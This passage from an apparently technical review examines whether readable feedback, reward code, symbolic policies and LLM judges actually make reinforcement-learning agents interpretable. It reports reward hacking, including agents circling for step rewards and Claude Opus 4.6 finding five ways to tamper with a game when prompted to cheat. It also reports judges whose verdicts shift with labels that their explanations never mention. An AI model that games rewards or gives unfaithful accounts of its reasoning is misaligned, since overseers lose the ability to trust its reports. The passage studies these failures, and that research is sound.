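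Feng and colleagues show an example from Frozen Lake in which ordinary reinforcement learning left the agent writing meaningless text before each move, while their own agent still wrote something informative. They present this as evidence of more active reasoning. In the first paper, the researchers acknowledged that they judged the written evaluations purely by how well the policy performed, and said they were working on a better measure. A simple test would be to swap the written evaluations of two moves and see whether the model that chooses between them makes a different choice. For the trained agent, the researchers could show people its evaluations of new positions and ask them to predict its moves.

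### An agent that reports the facts it attends to

Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu (2021), in *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language*, built HEX-RL, an agent that plays text adventure games such as *Zork*. It belongs with the other three methods because it explains its moves in words, but it learns from the game's score, in some runs with a bonus for discovering new facts, and not from comments on its play.

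As the agent explores, a language model answers questions such as "What am I carrying?" and stores the answers in a knowledge graph, a collection of short facts like "egg, in, forest". The graph's four parts cover the properties of objects, the objects the player has, the objects in the room, and locations. At each step the policy network calculates attention weights, which set how strongly each fact affects the decision. To explain a move, the program inserts the facts with the largest weights into sentence templates.

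In one example from *Zork*, the agent is in a kitchen and chooses to open a bottle. The explanation given is that the agent is in the kitchen, it has the bottle and the bottle is interactable. These facts may be true, but they would explain dropping the bottle equally well. The explanation lists conditions that make the action possible but gives no reason to prefer it to the alternatives.

HEX-RL also produces longer explanations that connect a move to a later goal. The program assembles these post hoc from 300 recorded games. It first looks for pairs of steps that occur in the same games. In every recorded game where the agent opened the egg, it also took the egg, so the program gives opening the egg as the reason for taking it. This is a sound inference about the game, but the agent might have taken the egg only because doing so scores five points.

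A second filter keeps the steps that are likely according to a language model trained on human play. The researchers hoped that this would make the explanations more natural. It may well do so, but how a human would have played is not evidence about why this agent acted as it did, so the filter doesn't make the explanations more faithful.

Of the four methods, Peng and colleagues' had the most extensive human evaluation. They recruited 40 people, most of whom did not know the games, and showed them pairs of explanations from a pool of 60. One explanation in each pair came from the knowledge graph, and the other was a phrase that a simpler attention mechanism had selected from the game's text. Participants judged which explanation made them more confident in the agent's choice, which seemed more human-like, and which helped them understand the choice. They preferred the knowledge graph explanations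 on all three questions, and the differences were statistically significant.

The answers to the three questions were closely related. The correlation between seeming human-like and being understandable was 0.89, so participants may have been reporting one general impression. Hase and Bansal had already found that people's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them anticipate a model's output. The preference for HEX-RL's explanations is therefore good evidence that they are plausible, but little evidence about whether they are faithful or help people predict the agent.

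In a further study, participants read a whole game and rated several statements on a five-point scale. They rated the longer explanations significantly higher than the step-by-step ones for making sense of the agent's actions in light of its goal, and about the same on everything else. One statement was that the reader felt confident of matching the agent's score by following the explanation. This is close to a test of simulatability, but it only measures confidence. The researchers could have let participants play the game and compared their scores with the agent's. A more direct test would have been to stop the game before each move, show participants the facts with the largest weights, and have them predict what the agent would do.

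To check faithfulness, the researchers would have to change a fact in the graph and see whether the agent changed its move. They could leave the bottle in the graph and remove only the fact that it is interactable. If the agent still opened the bottle, that would be evidence against the explanation, but not conclusive evidence, since the policy also receives the game's text directly and might have found the same information there. Deleting the bottle itself would prove very little, because the agent can only name objects in its graph and so could not open a missing bottle whatever its reasons.

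## The claim that symbolic rewards and programs make behaviour interpretable

A program that tells an agent to avoid wet floors must classify every tile as wet or dry, while the sentence "keep off the wet floor" leaves it unclear whether a damp tile counts. This precision is the main attraction of symbolic feedback, but "symbolic methods make agents interpretable" can mean three things: that people can read the reward, the policy itself, or a symbolic copy of a neural network policy. A copy helps only if it chooses the same actions as the network.

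### Rewards written as state machines

In most applications somebody has to program the reward, so Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, saw little reason to hide its structure from the agent. A reward machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. Events in the environment move it from one state to another, and each event can pay a reward. Suppose the warehouse robot starts with a box and has to take it past a scanner before delivering it. Three states are enough:

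| State | Event | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscanned | robot reaches the scanner | 0 | Scanned |
| Unscanned | robot crosses a wet tile | −1 | Unscanned |
| Scanned | robot crosses a wet tile | −1 | Scanned |
| Scanned | robot reaches the delivery point | +1 | Finished |

Anything else gives a reward of 0 and leaves the state unchanged. Formally, a simple reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δ_u, δ_r⟩. U contains the working states (Unscanned and Scanned), u₀ is the starting state and F contains the final states (here just Finished). δ_u gives the next state and δ_r gives the reward, each based on the current state and the events that have just happened. Their values are in the last two columns of the table.

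The machine lets the reward depend on what the robot has already done. Reaching the delivery point earns a reward of +1 after a scan and nothing before it, even if the sensor readings are the same. The policy receives the machine's state as an extra input, so its actions can depend on the stage of the task. Toro Icarte and colleagues used this structure to make agents learn faster and find better policies.

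A person can understand the table in a minute, but the table depends on a labelling function, which turns each step into events. Labelling is easy in Toro Icarte and colleagues' office example, because an event occurs whenever the agent stands on a marked square. In a real warehouse, a neural network might have to decide from a camera image whether a tile is wet, and the table would then depend on a component that people can't interpret.

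Even with perfect sensors, a reader needs the floor plan as well as the reward table to work out the behaviour. If every route to the scanner crosses two wet tiles, a full delivery returns less than staying at the dock, so the best policy is never to move.

### Reward code written by language models

Engineers often find out what a reward does by trying it. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were suboptimal. Eureka automates the process. GPT-4 read a simulator's source code and a description of the task, then wrote 16 candidate reward functions. The researchers trained a policy on each candidate and scored the policy with a separate measure of success. GPT-4 then received the best function and a written summary of how each part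 of the reward had changed during training, and wrote 16 more. After five independent runs of five rounds each, the best rewards outperformed ones written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks.

One of Eureka's published reward functions, for a robot hand that turns an object, shows how code can be readable and still mislead. It adds a reward for the right orientation and another for keeping a fingertip close to the object, then subtracts 0.2 times a quantity named `angular_velocity_penalty`. From the name, a reader would expect faster spinning to cost more. For any speed v above 0.5, however, the penalty is

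e^(−5(v − 0.5))

which shrinks as v grows. Spinning at a speed of 0.6 costs about 0.12, and spinning at 1.5 costs about 0.001. Below 0.5 there is no penalty at all. The function therefore discourages speeds just above the threshold and barely affects much faster ones. Anyone who works through the formula can discover this, but someone who trusts the variable names will get it backwards.

Later methods also judge reward code by its results. *Text2Reward*, by Xie and colleagues, turns a task description into executable reward code, which *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as "dense and interpretable". *RF-Agent* (2026) searches a tree of candidate functions, and *MLREF* (2026) reuses modules of reward code. Both system prompts specify that the function should help the agent learn the task and that the code should compile, but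 not that people should be able to follow it. *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) evaluates a reward by how well a simulated satellite network performs under the policy trained on it.

Training is necessary because even two lines of code can be hard to interpret correctly. Take this reward for the warehouse robot:

```
def reward(moved, delivered):
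    return 0.02 * moved + 1.0 * delivered
```

Both inputs are 1 if the event happened on that step and 0 otherwise. If a run ends at delivery or after 200 moves, the robot earns the most by circling until the last move and only then delivering, for a total of 200 × 0.02 + 1 = 5. Circling for all 200 moves without delivering earns 4, while delivering after 20 moves earns 20 × 0.02 + 1 = 1.4. Yet the code seems to describe a robot that delivers boxes, with a little encouragement to keep moving, because one delivery earns as much as 50 moves.

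The answer also depends on settings outside the code. Suppose there is no time limit, and each step multiplies the value of later rewards by γ. A robot next to the delivery point can earn 1.02 by delivering at once. Circling forever is worth

0.02 × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 0.02 / (1 − γ)

which is 2 if γ is 0.99 but only 0.4 if γ is 0.95. The same two lines of code therefore favour circling in one case and prompt delivery in the other.

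*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a grid game where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. A language model wrote a reward that included +0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to collect plenty of reward by walking in circles and completed the task only about 5% of the time. Across ten runs of this game, rewards the model wrote in one attempt led to an average success rate of 58%, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. Wang and colleagues estimate that 96% of the variation came from differences between the reward functions rather than from chance in training.

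They then let the model revise its code after short trial runs, using the results, warnings about suspicious patterns and a list of common mistakes. Average success rose to 97.6%. It was 68.6% with only the numerical results and 87.6% with the results and the list but no warnings, though ten runs were too few to separate the list's effect clearly from chance. Revision no longer had a reliable advantage when they gave the one-attempt version the same list. This is some evidence that a reader who knows what to look for can see faults in the code.

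Human experts may find this difficult too. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) asked 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning research to compare pairs of reward functions for a game in which an agent moves around 16 squares looking for food and water. The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty. Participants picked the function that trained the better policy 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and 55% of participants did no better than chance. One wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

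The participants did much better, at 93%, when they also saw a score showing how well each function agreed with an expert's ranking of 12 example runs. Muslimani and colleagues explain the score with a self-driving car that earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. Despite the large penalty, a policy that crashes on 10% of trips still averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. Safe driving, the 10% gamble, parking and crashing form six pairs. The reward's ranking matches a sensible person's on five pairs and differs on one, for a score of (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

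The study is small, and the researchers chose pairs of rewards that differed in misleading ways, such as scale. It also tested whether people could pick the better reward, which is easier than predicting what the agent will do. Still, the participants were experts, and the rewards were about as simple as anyone could write.

### Policies written as programs

When a policy is a readable program, people can study the agent's behaviour without having to infer it from the reward. An early example is programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning (PIRL), by Verma and colleagues. It searches for a policy among programs in a small, restricted language, using a trained neural network to guide the search. The result might be a few if-then rules for steering, which anyone who knows the language can run by hand.

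Language models can now write such programs directly. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write Python policies for two games with ten agents, all running the same program. In one game, Cleanup, apples grow only if the agents keep a river clean, but an agent loses a point for cleaning. After each round of play, the model received its previous code and either the average reward alone or the average reward plus four measures of how the group was doing, such as how equally the agents shared the rewards. The model revised the program three times.

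With the richer feedback, Gemini's final programs for Cleanup earned 2.75 points per time step across the group, compared with 1.79 with the reward alone. Claude's earned 1.37 with the richer feedback and 1.14 without it. In the other game, where agents mainly need to stay out of each other's way, the two kinds of feedback gave nearly equal results. Gallego explains this by what he calls feedback aliasing. In Cleanup, too few cleaners and too many can produce the same average reward but need opposite corrections. The extra measures distinguish the two problems, because the apples run out early when there are too few cleaners, and the cleaners do badly while the others do well when there are too many. Each condition had only three runs and the results overlapped, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

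The programs differed in strategy as well as in score. With the richer feedback, the models wrote programs that assigned more cleaners as pollution rose, whereas with the reward alone they gave agents fixed roles. A reader can predict from the code, but not from the scores, what each group will do when the river suddenly gets dirtier.

In a separate test, Gallego prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to cheat. It found five ways to tamper with the game from inside the policy code, which raised the reward by up to 59 times and also improved the group measures. These results would have looked like success on their own, but someone reading the program might have noticed a line that altered the game.

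A policy can also start from a person's own description. In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022) asked people to build decision trees for a taxi and for a car on a highway, then describe them in ordinary language. They trained a network to turn the descriptions back into trees, and it reproduced the tree exactly in 87% of taxi cases and 81% of highway cases. They then improved the trees with reinforcement learning. The best of 15 to 25 trees that started from language earned more reward than a tree that started at random, although picking the best one overstates how well a typical attempt would do.

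To make a tree trainable, the researchers had to soften its yes-or-no questions. At each branch, the policy follows both answers to some degree and blends the results. Suppose the warehouse robot's tree asks whether the left aisle is wet, and the current weights give 55% to "yes". The "yes" branch turns right 90% of the time and the "no" branch 20%, so the robot turns right with probability

0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.585

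After training, the researchers convert the soft tree into an ordinary one for people to read. In this example, the ordinary tree would follow only the "yes" branch and turn right 90% of the time. It therefore approximates the policy that training produced.

*InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) omits a different part of the policy from its explanation to users. A user gives instructions for driving a simulated racing car, and a language model turns them into a program that specifies, for example, that steering depends on the car's position in the lane and the direction of the road ahead. Training on the user's demonstrations then sets the program's numerical weights. In a study with 34 people, this produced more robust driving than a standard network trained on demonstrations alone. The English summary shown to users covers only the program's structure and some constants. If training changed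 a steering weight from 0.3 to −0.3, the car would steer the opposite way, but the summary would still correctly list what the steering depended on.

### How accurate a readable copy is

Many of the best policies are neural networks, so another approach is to leave the network alone and build a readable copy of it. The usual measure of such a copy is its fidelity, the share of states in which the copy and the original choose the same action:

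fidelity = (states where both choose the same action) / (all states tested)

VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, copies the network as a decision tree. It runs the network, records which action it takes in each state and fits a tree to the record. The tree then controls the agent for a while. Its mistakes may lead to states the network would never have reached, so VIPER adds the actions the network would take there to the record and fits a new tree. It repeats this several times and keeps the best tree. States where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward get more weight in the fitting, which makes the tree more likely to choose the right action in them.

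A fidelity of 95% sounds high, but an agent makes many choices in a run. If disagreements are independent, the chance that the copy and the network agree on all of 20 steps is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

or about 36%. Over 100 steps, it falls to 0.6%. For a 95% chance of agreement over 20 steps, the copy would need a fidelity of about 99.7% per step.

In practice, a copy's disagreements with the original policy are rarely independent. Suppose the copy is wrong on 5% of steps in runs of 20, which averages one wrong step per run. If every run contains exactly one wrong step, the copy never matches a whole run, but if all the wrong steps fall in the same 5% of runs, it matches the other 95% perfectly. Fidelity is 95% in both cases, so a test of a copy should also report agreement over whole runs.

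Fidelity also doesn't show which decisions the copy gets wrong. Suppose water affects only 4% of the robot's choices. A copy that ignores water but is right about everything else would have a fidelity of at least 96%, yet it would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether the robot avoids wet tiles. Other disagreements may not matter, such as when the copy and the robot choose different but equally short routes around a pillar.

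Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, build copies out of logical rules. One of their tests is a simulated warehouse in which two robots fetch requested shelves. The researchers first define the terms that a rule may use, such as what a robot is carrying and how far away the nearest shelf, goal or other robot is. They translate recorded states into these terms, and a program searches for the shortest set of rules that accounts for the recorded actions. One of the resulting rules says:

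```
forward :- V1 <= 1; ego(n); good_shelf(north, V1).
```

In other words, the robot moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north, which makes obvious sense. Another rule in the same set is just as easy to read but much harder to understand. It has a robot move forward when it is carrying an unrequested shelf and another robot is anywhere in view to the west.

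The researchers measure accuracy with an activation rate, which is how often the rules imply an action on the steps where the robot performed it. For the warehouse rules as a whole, the rate rose from about 8% early in training to a peak of almost 30%. (They define the overall figure as a sum over actions, so it is not quite a percentage of all steps.) The rules for picking up and putting down shelves did best, while those for moving around did poorly. Most rates fell when the researchers tested the rules in larger warehouses.

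Activation rate is also a weaker test than fidelity, because it does not penalise a rule for applying on steps where the robot did something else. The rule "always move forward" would score 100% for that action, even though it would apply on every other step too. So even the figure of almost 30% may overstate the rules' accuracy. Many of the rules look meaningful, as Veronese and colleagues say, but a person who relied on them would often be unable to predict the robot's next move, or would predict it wrongly.

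### Size, predicates and verification

Lipton's objection that long rule lists and deep trees are hard to follow applies to all these methods. A full tree with four levels of questions has 15 questions, and one with 12 levels has 4,095. Each question depends on a predicate, a term like "wet" or "close" that is true or false in a given state. Veronese and colleagues defined their predicates by hand. If a neural network learns the predicates instead, a short rule such as "turn right if feature 7 is active" is no easier to understand than the network.

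Even small programs can be hard to understand. Tambwekar and colleagues showed 231 people videos of a car on a highway and asked them to predict its next actions, first without an explanation and then with one. The explanation was a decision tree, one of two written descriptions (one of them simplified) or a program made of if-else statements, all for the same policy. People who saw the tree predicted best, with an estimated advantage over either description of just over one correct answer out of four. But participants rated the simplified description as more useful than the tree. They found the program harder to use than any other format, and one called it "functionally useless". Among people with little experience of computer science, the simplified description led to better predictions than the tree or the program.

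This is good evidence that trees can help people predict an agent's behaviour, and it includes a no-explanation condition, which Hase and Bansal's work showed to be necessary. However, the trees came from people, had at most four levels and described the car's policy exactly. A larger tree extracted from a network would be harder to read and might misdescribe the network's policy.

Defenders of symbolic policies can reply that a program is useful even if nobody can read all of it, because a computer can verify it. For a tree with 4,096 endings, a computer could check that the questions leading to every ending where the robot moves ahead rule out a wet tile in front. If they always do, the robot will never choose to drive onto a tile that its sensors report as wet. This proof covers every situation the tree can represent, including ones that never came up in testing. VIPER was designed partly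 to make such checks possible.

The proof does not cover tiles that the sensors wrongly report as dry, or dangers that nobody specified. It also applies only to the tree, which is a copy of the network, and the network may act differently in exactly the states that matter. Engineers can avoid this last problem by using the tree instead of the network to control the robot. It then no longer matters how closely the tree matches the network, only whether the tree does the job well enough.

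## When the reward comes from a model nobody can read

Two lines of reward code were enough to mislead a reader about the warehouse robot, but the reader could at least work through them. Nobody can work through a reward model, which often has billions of weights. Most of the material used to make it is readable, including the prompts, the responses, people's choices between responses and sometimes their written reasons. Premise 2 of the argument from readable feedback was that training rewards what the feedback describes. With a reward model, whether that is true depends on how much of the readable material affects the reward it outputs.

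### Fitting scores to comparisons

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether coffee raises blood pressure and gets two answers. One is clear but cites no sources, and the other cites sources but is muddled. An annotator picks the one they prefer. To train a reward model, r, on thousands of such choices, engineers usually link scores to choices with the Bradley-Terry model:

P = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

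Here x is the prompt, y_w is the response the annotator preferred, y_l is the one they rejected, and P is the probability the model assigns to that choice. If the two scores are equal, P is 50%. P is 73% if the preferred response scores one point higher and 95% if it scores three points higher.

Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the average of log P over all the comparisons (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*). Each comparison pushes on the gap between the scores with a strength of 1 − P. That strength is 0.05 for a choice the network already gave 95% and 0.95 for one it gave 5%, so the network learns mostly from the choices it gets wrong.

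Anyone can read the comparisons used to train a reward model, but the training formula uses only the annotators' choices, not their reasons. If an annotator wrote "I want to see where the claim comes from", the sentence would stay in the file without affecting the weights. The network can use any property that tends to separate preferred responses from rejected ones, such as sources, length or bullet points, and several scoring rules can fit the same choices. Engineers can compute the score of any response without being able to look up the rule behind it.

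### What a score leaves out

Suppose a judge reads the two coffee answers and writes a critique of each before scoring it. It calls one "clear but unsourced" and the other "sourced but muddled", and gives both 6 out of 10. The other two answers in the group each get 3. The mean is 4.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so under GRPO both answers that scored 6 get an advantage of +1.

The two updates differ because each makes the tokens of its own answer more probable, but neither depends on the critiques. If the judge had swapped the two critiques, the weights would have changed in exactly the same way. A person who read "clear but unsourced" in the training log would probably expect the policy to start citing sources, but this update makes the unsourced answer more likely.

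The policy could still learn to cite sources over many answers if those that are both clear and sourced regularly get 9. The content of the critiques can therefore reach the policy indirectly, as long as the scores depend on the qualities the critiques mention.

Tayal and colleagues arrange training methods by how much of the feedback's wording they keep. Some methods condition the policy on the whole critique. Others use the critique only to select which of the model's attempts go into the next round of training data. In process supervision, annotators assess each step of a solution, and training keeps a score for each step but drops the words. Preference training keeps the least, since it reduces a whole comparison of two responses to one number. Tayal and colleagues think that cheap judgements from language models increasingly justify this loss. Their argument is about cost and performance,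 but someone who hopes to learn about the policy from the critiques has a different reason to care about the lost wording.

A rubric keeps a little more of the structure. It lists criteria, a judge marks each one, and a program adds up the marks. People can read and adjust one part of this reward, the weight of each criterion. Suppose clarity and sourcing are worth five points each. The clear answer gets 5 + 1 and the sourced one gets 1 + 5, so anyone can see why they tie. A developer who cares more about sources can count them double, which changes the totals to 7 and 11.

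However, the policy still receives only the total, and a language model assigns the individual scores, such as 1 out of 5 for sourcing. People can read the table but not the component that supplies the facts, as with the reward machine that relied on a camera network.

### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

In a generative reward model, a language model writes out its reasons before it gives a verdict on two responses. This looks like a solution, because the reward now comes with an explanation. But engineers have mostly trained these models on the verdict alone. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, write the training objective as

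E[π(v* | ξ)]

where ξ is the prompt with its two responses, v* is the correct verdict, and π(v* | ξ) is the probability that the judge reaches it. The reasons do not appear. Two judges that are right equally often earn the same reward, even if one checks the facts and the other counts emojis. It is the problem of the two 6s again, this time in the training of the judge.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how often language-model judges' reasons match those of human experts. They took comparisons for which experts had written down their reasons, used GPT-5 to split these into separate points, and kept the cases with three to seven points. Each judge had to list five reasons and then give a verdict. Another language model matched the judge's reasons to the experts' points one to one, so that a single vague remark could not count several times. The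 best of the 19 judges found only about 40% of the experts' points per comparison, on average.

In one of their examples, the task is to write advertisements of up to 100 characters for a game called Tips. The experts preferred the response that kept to the limit and named the game. OpenAI's o3-mini also preferred it, but praised its emojis and its heading, "Under 100 Characters". This matched none of the experts' four points. The larger o3 matched three of them, pointing out that the other response was too long and never named the game.

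Training on verdicts made the reasons worse. The share of matched points fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Wang and colleagues then multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for matching the experts' reasons. This raised the share of matched points to 0.37 and almost eliminated one-sided praise. On creative-writing comparisons from different annotators, the gain over the starting model was much smaller, from 0.24 to 0.25.

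When the judge was rewarded for its reasons alone, it began giving verdicts that contradicted them. Nothing in that reward tied the verdict to the reasoning. A verdict therefore does not necessarily follow from the reasons written before it.

Wang and colleagues call a correct verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but that term usually refers to a model that behaves well in order to hide other aims, and the experiment didn't test for such aims. Agreement with experts is also an imperfect target, because a judge could find a real fault that the experts missed and get no credit for it. Even a second group of experts would probably not agree perfectly with the first.

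In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured "spurious correctness", the share of a judge's correct verdicts whose reasons miss the decisive point in a reference explanation. On one benchmark, two judges were almost equally accurate, Qwen3-14B at 74.1% and RRM-32B at 74.7%, but 40.0% of Qwen's correct verdicts had the wrong reasons, compared with 59.0% of RRM's. Lai and colleagues then used each judge to train the same small language model, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The model trained with Qwen kept improving on tests of general ability, coding and instruction following, while the one trained with RRM collapsed.

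Those two judges also differ in size and training, so something other than their reasons could have caused the collapse. A better-controlled comparison starts from one model and changes only how it learns to judge. Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone raised the spurious share from 40.0% to 46.9%, while a reward that also required the right reasons lowered it to 29.2%. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, training on verdicts alone made almost no difference, so the increase does not occur in every model. Judges trained for their reasons also produced better policies. Wang and colleagues found the same in creative writing, where policies scored 69% with the improved judge and 62% with the ordinary one.

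Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest spurious share of the judges Lai and colleagues tested. Its share was 5.6% on the benchmark where RRM-32B's was 59.0%, and below 2% on two others. These figures should be read with caution because Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations and graded every judge's reasons against them.

Sun and colleagues do without reference explanations and ask whether the judge's argument supports its verdict. Each criterion gets a weight and a value from −1 to 1, where positive values favour response A. Suppose sourcing has a weight of 0.6 and clarity 0.4. The judge chooses A, and its reasons establish that A is far clearer (a value of 1) but don't mention sources, so the value for sourcing could be anything from −1 to 1. In the worst case, the total is

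0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 1 = −0.2

A negative total means that B could be better even if everything the judge wrote is true. If the judge had also shown that the two responses were equally well sourced, the value for sourcing would be 0 and the total would be 0.4, which supports A. The method therefore treats a criterion the judge didn't address differently from a tie. It also checks whether the judge's claims match the responses and cover the important issues. Another language model lists those issues without seeing the judge's reasons.

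Training a judge based on Qwen3-8B to prefer the better-argued of two correct judgements raised its accuracy from 73.5% to 76.2% on one benchmark and from 48.3% to 52.0% on a harder one. But the check covers only the text of the argument, so a judge that chose an answer for its length and then wrote a sound argument about sources would still get full marks.

It is easy to make a coherent argument for a wrong conclusion. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, human annotators tried to infer each verdict from the judge's explanation. When the verdict was wrong, they recovered the judge's choice from 87% of the explanations and the correct choice from only 2%. A reader who finds that the reasons fit the verdict has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the verdict is right or what produced it.

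### Judges and irrelevant labels

To find out what produced a verdict, researchers have to change the input and see whether the verdict changes. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked language models to judge 100 pairs of answers to factual questions, with a made-up date on each answer. When the first answer was dated 2025 and the second 1950, GPT-4o chose the first 72% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the dates, it chose the first 42% of the time. At least 30 of the 100 verdicts therefore depended on the date. GPT-4o gave a short reason for every verdict, usually about clarity or completeness, and never mentioned the date.

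Preferring a recent answer to a factual question may be reasonable, since one from 1950 could be out of date. But if that was part of the judge's reason, a faithful explanation would have mentioned the date.

A larger follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), tested six models with labels for date, source, education, age, gender and ethnicity. On short stories, swapping the dates shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 percentage points, and its explanations again never mentioned them. Two models mentioned the dates more often on factual questions, Gemma 3 in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3-235B in 57%, though their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. On the stories, Gemma's explanations never mentioned the dates, even though its choices shifted by 31 points.

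The samples are small, and none of the six models is current. The acknowledgement rate covers all of a judge's explanations, including those for verdicts that would have been the same with any label. Those explanations are right to leave out the label, so a rate well below 100% doesn't necessarily mean that any explanations are inaccurate. But a rate of zero alongside a shift of 30 points or more means that some explanations left out a label that changed the verdict.

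Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, extended the test to the judges' explanations. The judges compared two summaries of a document, one from a language model and one from an older program. They saw the pair without labels, with true labels, with swapped labels, with an impressive but meaningless badge, or with swapped labels that the researchers later corrected. The researchers recorded when the verdict changed, and when it stayed the same but the explanation moved towards the label. They report that labels and badges substantially affected both verdicts and explanations.

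Their remedy is to make the judge first write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source document. The program then locks the notes, and the judge has to score the summaries from the notes alone. This reduced the influence of the labels more than asking the judge to reason through a list of criteria did. However, a label could still influence which quotations the judge picks. A judge that ignores labels completely may also misreport which feature of the summaries it responded to, so ignoring the labels is necessary for faithfulness but doesn't establish it.

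### Attempts to open the reward

Other researchers try to describe the reward without relying on anything the judge writes. In Inverse Constitutional AI, by Findeis and colleagues, a language model looks at people's comparisons and proposes principles that might explain their choices, such as "prefer the answer that cites sources". The method keeps the principles that fit the data best, then tests whether a language model that follows them can reproduce the original choices. But if sourced answers also tend to be longer, "prefer the longer answer" might reproduce the choices nearly as well. The principles describe the data, and a reward model fitted to the same data may have learned something else.

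A more direct option is to build the reward from named parts. ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, predicts separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and verbosity, and a second network weights them for each prompt. Its designers mainly tested whether the combined score ranks responses the way people do. They named each part after the ratings they trained it on, so the part called "honesty" predicts honesty ratings, but it might do so by detecting a confident tone.

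A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Nobody names these features in advance, but researchers hope that each one corresponds to one recognisable idea. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model with a sparse autoencoder built in, so that engineers can trace each score to a small number of features. This reward model needs only ordinary comparisons, not separate ratings for qualities such as honesty.

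The features still need names, and the names can be weak evidence of what the model tracks. *SparseRM* (2025) predicts preferences from features of this kind in Google's Gemma 2. For a test about truthfulness, its examples of prominent features include "WRONG, untrue remarks", "Negation or disagreement", "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling" and "Concluding or summarizing statements". These descriptions, which come from a public database, make it plausible that the model tracks whether a statement is true, but a feature for concluding statements could just as well reflect the style of the answers. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to switch the feature off or compare true and false answers written in the same style.

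*SAFER* (2025) finds safety-related features inside a reward model and tests them by using them to alter the preference data used for training, corrupting it in one experiment and cleaning it in another. If a feature is involved in how the model scores safety, changing the data it picks out should change the resulting model's safety. This test provides better evidence than a convincing label, although it doesn't show that the features make up the whole rule, only that they matter as a set.

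Researchers can also work backwards from the trained policy using inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that the policy's behaviour would maximise. Joselowitz and colleagues applied it to language models trained to be less toxic, checked the recovered rewards against human preferences, and used them to train new models. But each recovered reward was itself a neural network, so the method replaced one unreadable reward with another that was easier to obtain.

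Liu and colleagues start from a single bad response and look for the comparisons that led to it. In most reward models, the last step is linear, which means that the score is a weighted sum of the features φ that the previous layer outputs. For each training comparison, the researchers take the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. Then they search for a small set of nearby comparisons whose weighted average equals the features of the bad response:

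φ(bad response) = Σ ωᵢ (φ(preferredᵢ) − φ(rejectedᵢ))

The weights ωᵢ are positive and add up to 1. Because the score is linear, the bad response's score is the same weighted sum of the comparisons' score gaps. When no exact combination exists, the method uses the closest point that has one. If two comparisons have score gaps of 2 and 4, and their weights are 0.25 and 0.75, the bad response scores 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 4 = 3.5. A person can then read the two comparisons and perhaps see that an annotator made a mistake.

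To fix the problem, the researchers train the reward model to make the selected choices less probable, then adjust the policy to suit the new reward. They report that this improves the policy's responses. But the fix tests the explanation less well than it appears to, because lowering the gaps from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2 would lower the bad response's score to 1.75 by arithmetic, whether or not those comparisons had caused the high score. A more convincing test would be to remove the comparisons, retrain the reward model from scratch, and see whether the bad response still scores well. The method also identifies bad responses using other reward models and a cut-off that people chose, so it explains one opaque score partly by reference to others.

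### How a reward drifts from what it stands for

In the *R-Align* experiment with RRM-32B, the reward kept rising as the policy got worse. This can happen even if a reward model is accurate on average when training begins, because training favors the answers the model overrates. Suppose two answers are each worth 0, and the model scores one at +1 and the other at −1. Its average error is zero, but the policy learns to produce the first kind of answer, and eventually nearly everything it writes is overrated by one point.

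Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, measured this effect in a setting where the true reward could be obtained but took a lot of compute. Their policy proposes changes to how a small language model is trained, such as a different optimiser. The true reward is how much the change improves the model, which can only be measured by running the training. For most proposals, they instead used a prediction from GPT-6 Sol, which had 100 records of real experiments in its prompt. These predictions replaced the true reward just as a reward model fitted to comparisons would, although GPT-6 Sol's weights never changed.

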